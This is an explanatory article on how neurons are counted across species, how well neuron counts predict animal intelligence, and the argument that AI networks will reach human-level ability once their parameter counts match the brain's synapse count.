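# Neuron Counts, Intelligence and the Size of Neural Networks

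## Neurons, synapses, parameters and the argument that connects them

A neuron count is the number of nerve cells in a brain or part of one, and a parameter count is the number of adjustable values in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Both are measures of size. Biologists report that species with more neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer tissue of the mammalian brain, tend to be more intelligent. AI developers find that networks with more parameters tend to perform better. The human brain still has far more connections between neurons than current networks have parameters. Some writers combine these findings to predict that networks will reach human-level ability when they grow to the size of the brain.

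### Neurons and the parts of the brain

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. It receives them from other neurons through branches called dendrites, and if these signals exceed a threshold, it fires, sending a signal along a fibre called the axon. This response is all or nothing, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another, and learning can change its strength. Plus gives the human brain around 86 billion neurons and between 100 and 300 trillion connections, which works out at roughly 1,200 to 3,500 per neuron.

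On average, only 16 billion of those neurons, or 19%, are in the cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of the anatomy. Most mammals have a similar share there. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that across mammals the cerebellum gains about four neurons for every one that the cortex gains. A neuron count for a mammal's whole brain is therefore mostly a count of its cerebellum. Anatomists long regarded the cerebellum as a controller of movement, but more recent findings indicate that it also plays some part in human thought.

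Whether elephants or humans have more neurons depends on which part of the brain one counts. An elephant's brain has more neurons than a human's, but most of them are in the cerebellum. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports 5.6 billion neurons in the African elephant's cortex, about a third as many as the human cortex has.

The pallium is the upper forebrain of vertebrates, and in mammals it includes the cortex. Birds have no six-layered cortex, so writers who mention a crow's "cortical neurons" mean the neurons in its pallium. The differences between the bird pallium and the mammalian cortex take up much of *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Most mammalian cortex has six horizontal layers, and its neurons also line up in vertical columns. The bird pallium has neither, and its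 neurons sit in clusters called nuclei. The two lineages separated more than 300 million years ago. Anatomists still dispute whether the cortex and the bird pallium evolved from the same older structure or arose separately, though the most common type of cell in the mammalian cortex is also common in the bird pallium. Birds also kept a relatively small cerebellum, so most of their neurons are in the forebrain.

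### Artificial neurons, weights and parameters

Artificial neural networks began as a simplified description of biological ones. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who were trying to explain how the nervous system works, treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. They argued that a network of these devices could carry out simple calculations with true and false statements. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces the foundation of artificial intelligence to that model.

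An artificial neuron, often called a unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. An input with a weight of 2 counts twice as much as one with a weight of 1, and an input with a negative weight lowers the sum. The Computer History Museum's *How Do Neural Network Systems Work?* describes a version in which the unit sends a signal to other units if the sum is above a threshold. Modern networks mostly use functions that give a graded output instead of an on-off one.

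A parameter is any number in the network that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights. Others are biases, which a unit adds to its sum regardless of its inputs. A language model's parameters also include a table of starting values for every token (a word or piece of a word). According to a rough breakdown from the University of New Mexico, about half the parameters in a typical mid-sized language model are in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and about 38% are in attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens. What a model has learned depends on the combined effect of a great many parameters, as the French technology site Clubic explains, and no single parameter contains a fact that can be read from it.

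Training is the search for good parameter values. The network makes a prediction, and a program measures how far it is from the right answer, then calculates how to change all the parameters at once to reduce the error slightly. This is repeated over a huge number of examples. Clubic likens the process to setting an equaliser with billions of sliders. After training, the model uses the same values for every question.

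A network's neuron count and parameter count can grow at different rates. If every unit in a layer of 100 connects to every unit in a second layer of 100, the network has 200 units and 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights. Doubling the size of both layers doubles the units to 400 but quadruples the weights to 200 × 200 = 40,000. The number of weights also depends on how the units are arranged. The same 400 units in four layers of 100 have only three sets of connections between them, for a total of 30,000 weights.

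| Arrangement | Units | Weights (biases left out) |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Two layers of 200 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Four layers of 100 | 400 | 30,000 |

Each neuron in a brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, unlike the units in a fully connected layer, which connect to every unit in the layer before. If each of 86 billion neurons had a synapse with every other, the total would be more than 10 million times the highest estimate above. If a brain's neurons doubled in number and each kept the same number of connections, its synapses would also double.

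### How the comparison reached AI forecasting

AI Impacts studied animal brains for what they might imply about AI. If evolution made some species more intelligent mainly by giving them more neurons, then AI might need little more than bigger hardware. If it did so mainly by improving the brain's design, someone would first have to find the equivalent improvements for computers. AI Impacts called these explanations "More is Better" and "Structural Improvements". It accepted that both kinds of change had played a part, but how much each had contributed was an open question.

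Birds offered a way to test whether intelligence is limited by brain design, because they are the only animals outside the mammals whose differently built forebrain has reached the neuron numbers of a small primate. If primates had turned out much cleverer than birds with equally many neurons, that would have pointed to design as the bottleneck. Equal performance would mean that at least two designs work and, more speculatively, that workable designs are fairly easy to find given enough neurons. A separate line that became intelligent is also much better evidence than the primates about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Humans are primates, and only an intelligent species can ask the question, so the fact that our own line became intelligent reveals little. The study, in which survey participants rated descriptions of the behaviour of two monkeys and two parrots, weakly supported the view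 that similar neuron numbers bring similar abilities.

The following month, the blogger Scott Alexander discussed the study in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019). He asked why elephants are not more intelligent than people, given that their brains are bigger. The usual answer had been the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is brain size divided by the size expected for an animal of the same body mass. Alexander thought EQ worked most of the time but was "kind of a hack". For example, capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than chimpanzees but are less intelligent. The number of cortical neurons seemed to him a better predictor of intelligence. Larger animals generally have larger neurons, so a bigger brain does not necessarily contain many more of them, but primates are largely an exception and birds have evolved extremely small neurons. He gave figures of about 7,000 neurons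 per milligram of brain tissue in elephants, 25,000 in humans and up to 200,000 in birds.

Alexander did not claim that the neuron count explained everything. He quoted a review by Dicke and Roth in which the best fit to mammalian intelligence also includes how tightly neurons are packed, how far apart they are and how fast signals travel between them. He also acknowledged that the pilot whale was a problem, since by one estimate it has about 37 billion cortical neurons, twice as many as a human. He offered a few possible explanations, then dismissed the problem with a joke. His conclusion also concerned cortical neurons, whereas AI Impacts had matched its birds and monkeys on neurons in the whole brain. These comparisons differ because so many of a monkey's neurons are in its cerebellum.

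Alexander drew two lessons for AI. Engineers had little reason to imitate the columns of the primate cortex, since birds do as well without them. And if AI systems came to do the same thing as animal brains, "their abilities may scale linearly-ish with available computing power", which he expected to grow tenfold every 5 to 12 years. For reference, he added that giraffes have a tenth as many neurons as humans. A single tenfold increase would then cover the gap from giraffe to human. He was half joking, and the argument depended heavily on AI systems doing the same thing as animal brains, but he was still inferring a rate of progress in machines from a pattern among animals.

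Scott Alexander earlier measured the size of machines by computing power, but by 2025 he had switched to neurons. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, an essay on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, discusses AIs "with more neurons" alongside animals with more neurons, and describes parameters in passing as a related quantity.

### The premises and the conclusion

Writers who use the argument seldom lay it out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs:

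1. Species with more cortical neurons are more intelligent.
2. The number of neurons is a cause of this.
3. Larger artificial networks perform better.
4. Both are cases of one relation between size and ability.
5. Parameters can be compared with synapses, and current networks have far fewer parameters than the human brain has synapses.

*Conclusion:* closing the gap would bring human-level ability.

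Premises 1 and 3 are general statements that observation can check, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. A developer can train two networks that differ only in size, so the finding that larger networks perform better supports a fair claim that size is the cause. Nobody can breed a monkey with twice the cortical neurons and no other changes, and species differ in body, diet, social life and much else, so the argument needs a separate premise about cause for animals.

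That premise is an inference. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a paper on the developing human brain, relays it cautiously, saying that superior human abilities "might simply reflect the largest total number of neurons". But elephants have more neurons in total than humans, so the argument is stronger if it refers to cortical neurons. In his 2025 essay, Alexander more boldly infers that intelligence depends heavily on the number of neurons. He bases this on the pattern across animals, the higher average IQ of people with bigger brains, and the better performance of bigger AI models.

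The fourth premise is the largest inference, because it applies a pattern from living things to machines. *Will scaling work?* (2023), by the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, contains a version of it. Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass, whereas in rodents and insectivores the number of neurons grows more slowly than brain size. To him this suggests that primates evolved an unusually scalable brain design, much as the transformer, the design behind current language models, gains more from added size than earlier designs did. He gives the idea to "Believer", one of two invented debaters, in an appendix on subjects he says he does not understand well enough to settle.

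Those who accept a common relation disagree on its shape. Alexander guessed that it was close to a straight line. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), an essay by a machine-learning blogger, argues that animals and networks both follow power laws, in which each further gain requires multiplying size, so that doubling a model falls well short of doubling its performance. A hundredfold increase in size would multiply ability by 100 if ability rose in proportion to size, but by only about 1.6 if it rose as size to the power 0.1, an exponent chosen here only for illustration. Neither author offers a unit for measuring ability across both animals and machines.

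Premise 5 combines an estimate that the brain has more synapses than networks have parameters with a judgement, based on what synapses and parameters do, that the two can be compared. The largest models now have more than a trillion parameters. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* makes the simplest version of the comparison, treating each parameter as a connection. In the discussion that followed, its author conceded that this fails where a network uses the same weight in several places, and that describing one synapse might take more than one number. The premise also switches from neurons, the unit used in the animal evidence, to synapses, so the argument needs some account of how synapses vary between species. *The elephant brain in numbers* lists that among the comparisons still to be made.

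Simple Heart's *Why Brains Beat AI*, which rejects the argument, gives one of the clearest statements of its conclusion, the forecast that networks will rival the brain in size, sophistication and ability when they reach a few hundred trillion parameters. This forecast requires more than ability rising with size in the same way in brains and networks, because ability could still be much higher in one than in the other at any given size. Such differences exist among animals. The 2022 essay on scaling laws places primates on a better curve than most other species. For equal size to bring equal ability, artificial networks would have to lie on the human curve, with one parameter contributing as much to ability as one synapse.

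## How neurons are counted and which species have the most

Researchers estimate the number of neurons in a large brain by counting a few hundred or a few thousand cells in samples and multiplying. Some parts of the brain hold several times as many neurons per milligram as others, so the estimate depends on where the samples come from. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traces published estimates for the whole human brain from 3 billion neurons in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981. Around 1991, writers settled on 100 billion as the usual figure without citing any study that had measured it.

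### Stereology

Stereology is a family of methods for estimating what a solid object contains from slices of it. To count neurons this way, a researcher cuts the brain into thin sections and examines some of them, taken at regular intervals, under a microscope. The researcher marks out small counting frames at regular intervals on each of these sections, then focuses up and down through the tissue to count the neurons in a small box under each frame. Dividing the count by the share of the tissue inside the boxes gives an estimate of the total. If the boxes contain one part in 100,000 of the cortex, each neuron counted stands for 100,000.

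The slices keep the anatomy intact, so they also show which regions the neurons are in. The main danger is undersampling. If there are too few boxes, or the boxes are so small that most are empty, counting a handful more or fewer neurons changes the estimated total by billions. People also differ over which cells to count, and tissue shrinks by an uncertain amount during preservation. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*, a review of more than 100 studies using various methods, found that even in mice, whose brains are small, estimates for the same type of cell in the same region commonly had a standard deviation of more than half the mean.

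### The isotropic fractionator

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a fellow neuroscientist, Roberto Lent, published a different method in 2005. It deals with uneven density by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid before anyone takes a sample ("isotropic" means the same in every direction). The steps are:

1. Cut the brain into its main parts, such as the cortex and the cerebellum, then into smaller blocks, and weigh them.
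2. Grind each block in a detergent that dissolves the outer membranes of the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei is the number of cells.
3. Add a dye that makes DNA glow blue, shake the liquid, and count the nuclei in about four tiny samples under a microscope.
4. Multiply the average number of nuclei per unit of volume by the volume of the liquid. This gives the number of cells of all kinds.
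5. Treat another sample with an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons. Examine at least 500 nuclei, and multiply the share that carry the antibody by the total number of cells.

Suppose the samples average 100 nuclei in 100 nanolitres, or one per nanolitre. If the liquid fills 50 millilitres (50 million nanolitres), it contains 50 million nuclei. If 150 of the 500 nuclei examined carry the antibody, 30% of the cells are neurons, so the block held 15 million neurons.

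Because shaking spreads the nuclei evenly, samples from one block usually differ by less than 10%. Mixing does not remove other errors. The calculation assumes that no cells were lost during grinding and that every cell had exactly one nucleus, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* points out. Some types of neuron, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, do not produce NeuN, but there are too few of them to affect a total much. Old tissue is a bigger problem. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) could not use the antibody on a hyena's brain that had spent too long in preservative, and had to identify neurons by the look of their nuclei. Grinding also destroys the anatomy, so the count for a block does not show how its neurons were arranged.

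The fractionator and stereology agree when researchers use both carefully. In *How to count cells*, Herculano-Houzel, von Bartheld and colleagues (2015) judged the fractionator about as reliable as rigorous stereology. Stereology specialists reached a similar view in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Their counts of cells in four Danish brains, excluding the cerebellum, were compatible with the fractionator's, and they accepted the method as reliable for total counts if the stain identifies the cells correctly.

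Counts made with the fractionator put the human brain at 86 billion neurons and about 85 billion other cells. Most of the other cells are glia, which support and insulate neurons. Before these counts, neuroscientists had believed for half a century that glia outnumbered neurons by ten to one, according to *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016).

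### How brain mass grows with the number of neurons

With counts from dozens of species made in the same way, Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators could ask how much heavier a brain gets as it gains neurons. They fitted power laws of the form

mass = c × (number of neurons)ᵇ

where c and b are constants for a group of animals. If b were 1, mass would grow in step with the number of neurons. Across non-primate mammals b is about 1.29 for the whole brain, and across primates it is about 1.13. A non-primate brain with ten times the neurons is therefore 10 to the power 1.29, or about 19.5, times as heavy. For a primate brain the figure is about 13.5.

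The difference is larger in the cortex, where the exponents are about 1.58 for non-primates and 1.09 for primates. A cortex with ten times the neurons is about 38 times as heavy in non-primates but only about 12 times as heavy in primates. Equivalently, a cortex ten times as heavy has about 4 times the neurons in non-primates and about 8 times in primates.

Larger non-primate brains have fewer neurons per milligram because their neurons, including all their branches, are bigger. The other brain cells hardly change in size, and their number grows almost in proportion to brain mass across mammals, including primates, with an exponent of 1.05. On this account, neuron density in the primate cortex fell much less than in other mammals as primates gained neurons, rather than primates evolving an unusually dense cortex from scratch.

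These rules describe groups, and some species depart from them. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found that a brown bear's cortex weighs 222 grams and a cat's 24 grams, yet both contain about 250 million neurons. Raccoons, by contrast, have about twice as many neurons as expected. Humans also depart from some versions of the rules. The equation that predicts cortical neurons from brain mass in primates gives 24.5 billion for a human, 50% more than the 16.3 billion counted. A prediction for an unexamined species could easily be wrong by that much.

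### Why birds fit so many neurons into small brains

In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues used the fractionator to count neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows and ravens. These brains had about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* reports that some of these birds have as many neurons in the pallium as some primates.

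Birds' neurons are smaller and therefore closer together. The usual explanation is that a light brain helps a bird fly, so natural selection favoured small cells. *Bird brains*, a commentary on this research, adds that short distances between neurons may speed up communication. But weight cannot be the only reason, because parrots and songbirds have more neurons for their body size than other birds, most of which also fly. Some fish also have high neuron densities.

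*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compared reptiles, birds and mammals, and found that birds and mammals have far more neurons in the forebrain and cerebellum than reptiles do. Birds and mammals evolved these high numbers separately. The results suggest that major changes in the relation between brain size and neuron number are rare, since as few as four in more than 300 million years could account for the pattern. Between these changes, lineages mostly gained or lost neurons as their brains grew or shrank, while the relation stayed the same.

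Birds also divide their neurons between the pallium and the cerebellum differently from mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, songbirds have 0.98 and other birds have 0.7. Mammals have only 0.26.

### The counts

The table lists eleven species by number of cortical or pallial neurons. The chimpanzee and gorilla totals are predictions from the primate rule, based on brain masses of 449 and 574 grams. The same rule gives about 81 billion neurons for a human brain of 1,509 grams, close to the counted total.

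| Species | Whole brain | Cortex (mammals) or pallium (birds) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Gorilla | about 34 billion | 8–9 billion | Total predicted from brain mass; cortex estimated |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 6–7 billion | Total predicted from brain mass; cortex by isotropic fractionator |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
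| Minke whale | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 530 million | Isotropic fractionator |
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 250 million | Isotropic fractionator |
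| Mouse | 71 million | 14 million | Isotropic fractionator |

The ranking depends heavily on whether it uses neurons in the whole brain or only those in the cortex or pallium, and not only for the elephant. The raven and the dog have nearly equal totals, but the raven has more than twice as many neurons in its pallium as the dog has in its cortex. The macaw has half the macaque's total, but slightly more neurons in its pallium than the macaque has in its cortex.

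The dog figure is an average of two animals, and the cat figure comes from one. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues also counted 545 million cortical neurons in a lion and 495 million in a striped hyena. The title of their paper nevertheless ranks dogs first, because one of the two dogs, a golden retriever, had more than the lion. With only one or two animals per species, differences this small are weak evidence of a difference between species.

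### The elephant

The African elephant's cortex weighs 2,848 grams, more than twice as much as a human's. But *The elephant brain in numbers* reports about 3,700 neurons per milligram of its grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the neurons), compared with about 21,000 in humans. The elephant has about 11,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortical surface, compared with about 80,000 in humans.

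This low density is normal for an animal of the elephant's kind, since its cortex has about as many neurons as the rule for its closest relatives predicts. Its cerebellum is unusual, with 45 neurons for every one in the cortex instead of the usual four. The elephant has 5.6 billion neurons in its cortex and 251 billion in its cerebellum, compared with the roughly 23 billion expected there at the usual ratio.

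Nobody knows what the extra neurons do. The researchers who counted them suggest that they process signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate over long distances. They doubt that the extra neurons work together with the cortex, because the cortex did not grow to match. The idea is plausible, but they had no anatomical study of the connections to test it. If it is right, the elephant's total neuron count is a poor guide to its cognitive abilities.

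The brown bear and the minke whale, which have no trunks, also have high ratios, at 37 to 1 and 17 to 1 respectively.

### The whales

Whales posed a more serious difficulty. Scott Alexander acknowledged that the estimate of 37.2 billion cortical neurons in the long-finned pilot whale was a problem. That estimate came from stereology. Other stereology studies estimated 12.8 billion for the minke whale, about 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and 43.1 billion for the killer whale.

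Herculano-Houzel had predicted that the figures were much too high, because whales descend from the even-toed hoofed mammals, whose large brains have sparsely packed neurons. She and her colleagues later tested the prediction on a minke whale killed by commercial whalers off Iceland. A team removed its brain within an hour of death. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, divided half of the cortex into 148 blocks, ran each through the fractionator and doubled the result.

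They found 3.2 billion neurons in the whale's cortex, a quarter of the earlier estimate. The rule for non-primate mammals predicts 3.4 billion for a cortex of that mass, and the primate rule predicts 35.9 billion. The whole brain had 57.5 billion neurons, 94% of them in the cerebellum.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the older figure to undersampling. Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg, who made the 2007 estimate, used 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons in each brain, so each neuron counted represented about 60 million. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues calculate that the average frame contained less than one neuron, assuming about 20 frames per section.

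Other cells are much more common than neurons in a whale's cortex, so the same frames would have caught enough of them. This fits the results, since the two studies agree about glia but disagree about neurons. Eriksen and Pakkenberg estimated 98 billion glia. The new count gave 133 billion non-neuronal cells, about a third of which probably line blood vessels, leaving some 89 billion glia.

Neuron density is further evidence against the old figure of 12.8 billion neurons. In the new study, density ranged from about 1,200 to 4,500 neurons per milligram across blocks of grey matter. The old figure would require an average of about 11,300 per milligram, more than twice the density of the densest block.

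Undersampling explains why the old estimate was unreliable better than it explains why the estimate was too high. Sparse sampling should also make some estimates too low, but Eriksen and Pakkenberg averaged five brains, and the figures for other species were also high. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues identify a more specific error in the study behind the killer whale figure, which averaged the neuron densities of the cortical layers without accounting for their thickness. The outermost layer in whales is thick and has few neurons, so giving it the same weight as thinner layers makes the average too high.

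Alternatively, the new count may be too low because the antibody failed to mark many neurons. The agreement about glia does not rule this out, since another 9.6 billion neurons miscounted among the 133 billion other cells would hardly change that total. But the same antibody marked 54 billion neurons in the whale's cerebellum, about as many as expected, and the cortical count matched a rule derived from other animals. It would be a strange coincidence if the antibody failed only in the cortex, and by just the amount needed to produce that match.

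The new figure still comes from one half of one brain, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues acknowledge that the animal may not have been typical. They expect individuals of a species to vary by 20% to 50%, much less than the fourfold gap between the estimates. So a single healthy whale is weak evidence for the exact number, but fairly strong evidence against 12.8 billion.

The minke whale evidence is weaker for other whales. The minke is a baleen whale, which filters its food from the water, whereas pilot whales and killer whales are toothed whales, a branch that includes the dolphins. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues assume that the rule for hoofed mammals holds for both branches, and use brain mass to predict 3.0 billion cortical neurons for the short-finned pilot whale and 4.7 billion for the killer whale.

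Nobody has recounted the long-finned pilot whale, the species with the 37.2 billion. The nearest thing to a recount is of its short-finned relative. Kamilla Avelino-de-Souza used the fractionator on that species for her 2018 doctoral thesis and reported 11.8 billion, four times the later prediction. *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026), a blog post, quotes an email from Herculano-Houzel about the discrepancy. Herculano-Houzel recalled that the specimen had been in preservative for a very long time, and that the team could count nuclei but could not be sure which belonged to neurons. She said they now had a better-preserved beluga, also a toothed whale, to count.

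Until someone publishes that count, the question of toothed whales remains unresolved. If 11.8 billion were correct, pilot whales would have more cortical neurons than any ape except humans, though still fewer than the human average, and the rule for hoofed mammals would not hold for them.

Kai Caspar and colleagues oppose using neuron counts to infer the intelligence of dinosaurs. One of their arguments was that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but no greater cognitive ability. Because the minke count meant that the older whale figures might be far too high, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues withdrew that argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (December 2025) but kept their other objections.

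### How certain is the human figure?

The estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four brains. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) used the fractionator on the brains of men who had died at 50, 51, 54 and 71 without cognitive impairment. Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, worked out from the published average, spread and range that the individual counts were 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion.

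An average of four people can differ a good deal from the average of everyone. The standard way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, which for a small sample is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains and t is a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. With a mean of 86.1 billion, s = 8.1 billion, n = 4 and t = 3.18, the margin is about 13 billion. The data therefore support an average for men of anywhere between 73 and 99 billion.

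The only other study of whole human brains that Goriely could find used the same method and got a lower count. In 2013, Lent's group reported counts of 62 to 72 billion neurons, averaging 67 billion, in five women aged 71 to 84. The same calculation gives an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the interval for men.

Goriely considered several explanations for the gap and found none satisfactory. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their average up in proportion to mass would raise it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not tend to have more neurons. He knew of no evidence that men and women with brains of equal weight have different numbers of neurons, and the cortex seems to lose few neurons in healthy ageing. The two research groups may also have introduced different errors when dissecting or preserving the tissue. Goriely concluded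 that we don't know the number of neurons in the human brain.

Two researchers who had worked on the method replied in 2025. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defended the figure and stressed how difficult it is to obtain and study human brains after death, though he too recommended caution in using such estimates. Christopher von Bartheld, in a reply summarised in the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), conceded that no single number could be right for everyone, because people differ in age, sex, brain mass and life history. He still considered rough averages and ranges useful.

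The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither reply adds new brains, so Goriely's calculation still holds, and "roughly 60 to 100 billion" describes the evidence better than 86 billion. That range is narrow enough for comparing humans with other animals. Even the lowest of the nine human counts is more than twice the total predicted for a chimpanzee, and the highest is well under half the elephant's. The figure of 16.3 billion for the human cortex also comes from the four men, but it would have to be almost twice the true human average for gorillas to match us.

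Goriely was more worried about how other researchers use the number, since it is one of the data points from which they derive the scaling rules. He noted that counts for other species have the same sampling problem. It is often worse, because the figures for the cat, the elephant and the minke whale each come from half of a single brain.

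## How well neuron counts predict animal intelligence

To test whether species with more neurons are more intelligent, researchers need a neuron count and an intelligence score for each species. The scores are much less reliable than the counts. In most of the well-known studies, researchers measured brain size instead of counting neurons, and others later compared the results with neuron counts from different animals.

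### Measures of animal intelligence

The simplest measure of animal intelligence is a single task given to many species in the same way. In the cylinder task, a common example, an animal first learns to take food out of an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal passes if it still goes to an end instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. Scores are easy to compare across species, but they cover only one skill.

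A test battery combines results from many tasks. If the same species tend to do well on all of them, the combined score measures general ability better than any single result. According to AI Impacts, very few researchers have given a whole battery to individual animals, so the usual method is to assemble one for each species from separate experiments. But if a lemur and a monkey behave differently in separate experiments, the cause may be a quirk of the experiments, as National Geographic's *this is how you study the evolution of animal intelligence* points out. *The lemur baseline* avoids this problem by comparing lemurs with monkeys and apes on one standard set of tests, the Primate Cognition Test Battery. When AI Impacts looked for similar data on birds in 2019, it found too few shared tests to assemble a battery.

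Researchers can also count reports of clever behaviour in the wild. *Behavioral flexibility* recounts how Louis Lefebvre and colleagues searched the bird literature for anecdotes about new ways of feeding, and found more of them for groups of birds with larger forebrains for their body size. AI Impacts cites a 2011 study of primates by Reader and colleagues, in which species with many reports of one kind of clever behaviour, such as tool use, tended to have many reports of other kinds. The reports also had a correlation of 0.7 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match) with scores from laboratory tests.

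Motivation, bodies and senses affect all of these measures. An animal may fail a task because it is not hungry or because the apparatus frightens it. An animal with hooves may understand a problem but be unable to carry out a solution that requires hands. Many laboratory tasks also depend on sight. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, Herculano-Houzel explained that moles and shrews rely so heavily on smell that they have more neurons in the olfactory bulb, which processes it, than in the whole cortex. A visual task, such as reaching food behind a clear wall, would therefore be a poor test of what they can work out.

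Using a battery of tasks averages out the quirks of individual tasks, but not a bias that they all share. Reports from the wild are biased in a different way, because people watch some species more than others and notice different things about them. For example, AI Impacts found that primatologists took a great interest in their animals' calls, while ornithologists treated calls much more casually.

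### Brain size and the encephalization quotient

Before anyone could count neurons quickly, most comparisons used brain size. Larger bodies need more brain tissue to run them, so many researchers corrected for body size, on the theory that any extra tissue was available for thinking. The encephalization quotient (EQ) makes this correction by dividing an animal's actual brain mass by the mass expected for its body size.

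In Harry Jerison's version for mammals, the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 × (body mass in grams)^(2/3). For a 65-kilogram person, this gives 194 grams. An actual brain of 1,350 grams is seven times as heavy, so the person's EQ is 7. A 5-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of about 3.5 kilograms, so if its brain weighs 4.5 kilograms, its EQ is 1.3.

EQ therefore ranks humans above elephants, as most people expect, but it misranks other species. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas but lower cognitive ability, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes. A gorilla's EQ is low partly because its body is so large.

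EQ can also change when the brain does not. If a species evolves to half its former body mass and keeps the same brain, its EQ rises by 59%. This is a practical problem in carnivores, whose brain size has lagged behind changes in body size during their evolution, according to *Why big brains?*. Researchers have not found such a lag in primates. But according to *Whatever you want*, body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, so EQ, which removes the effect of body size, ranks them on the remaining less than 10%.

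In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues compared EQ with plain brain size as predictors of general ability in non-human primates. Their ability scores came from a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022), which reused the scores, reports that the meta-analysis estimated one general score for each genus from tasks such as telling objects apart, picking the odd one out and learning that the rewarded choice has switched. Overall brain size predicted these scores best, and EQ did worse. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls the result counterintuitive, because so many researchers had assumed that brain size should be corrected for body size.

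Deaner and colleagues measured brain size, not neuron counts. The two are hard to separate among primates, because brain mass increases only slightly faster than the number of neurons from one species to another. The result therefore fits a theory based on neuron counts and one based on brain mass equally well.

Reviewers disagree about how firmly later work supports Deaner. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* reports that either absolute brain size or the relative size of the neocortex (the six-layered part of the cortex) consistently predicts primates' abilities better than relative brain size does. Caspar and colleagues cite a review that found the evidence ambiguous even in primates, the group with the most data.

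### Self-control in 36 species

Evan MacLean, Brian Hare and Charles Nunn led a team of 58 scientists who tried to solve the problem of mismatched experiments by giving the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. They published the results in 2014. Each animal did ten trials of the cylinder task. In the other task, called A-not-B, the animal repeatedly finds food under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. An animal that still searches A has failed to overcome its habit.

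Absolute brain volume best predicted success. Brain volume relative to body size had no significant effect across all the species. Among the primates it did predict success, but less strongly than absolute volume. Primates with more varied diets also did better, but those in larger groups did not. Like Deaner's study, this one had no neuron counts.

The cylinder scores include some large exceptions to the overall pattern. Capuchins passed 96% of trials and gorillas 94%, although a gorilla's brain is seven times as large. Coyotes passed 95%, but grey wolves, whose brains are one and a half times as large, passed only 77%. The western scrub jay, with a brain of 2.9 cubic centimetres, scored nearly as high as the wolf, whose brain is 127 cubic centimetres.

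Some critics doubt that the tasks measured self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, disputes that the study provides insights into how self-control evolved. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a bigger one later, and neither task offered that choice. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, agree, and prefer the term "motor self-regulation" for holding back a useless movement. They also object that each animal had only one A-not-B trial and that nine species never took this test. Another objection is that the test used three containers. Searching the middle one apparently counted as a lapse of self-control, even though it never held food and no animal had formed a habit of looking there.

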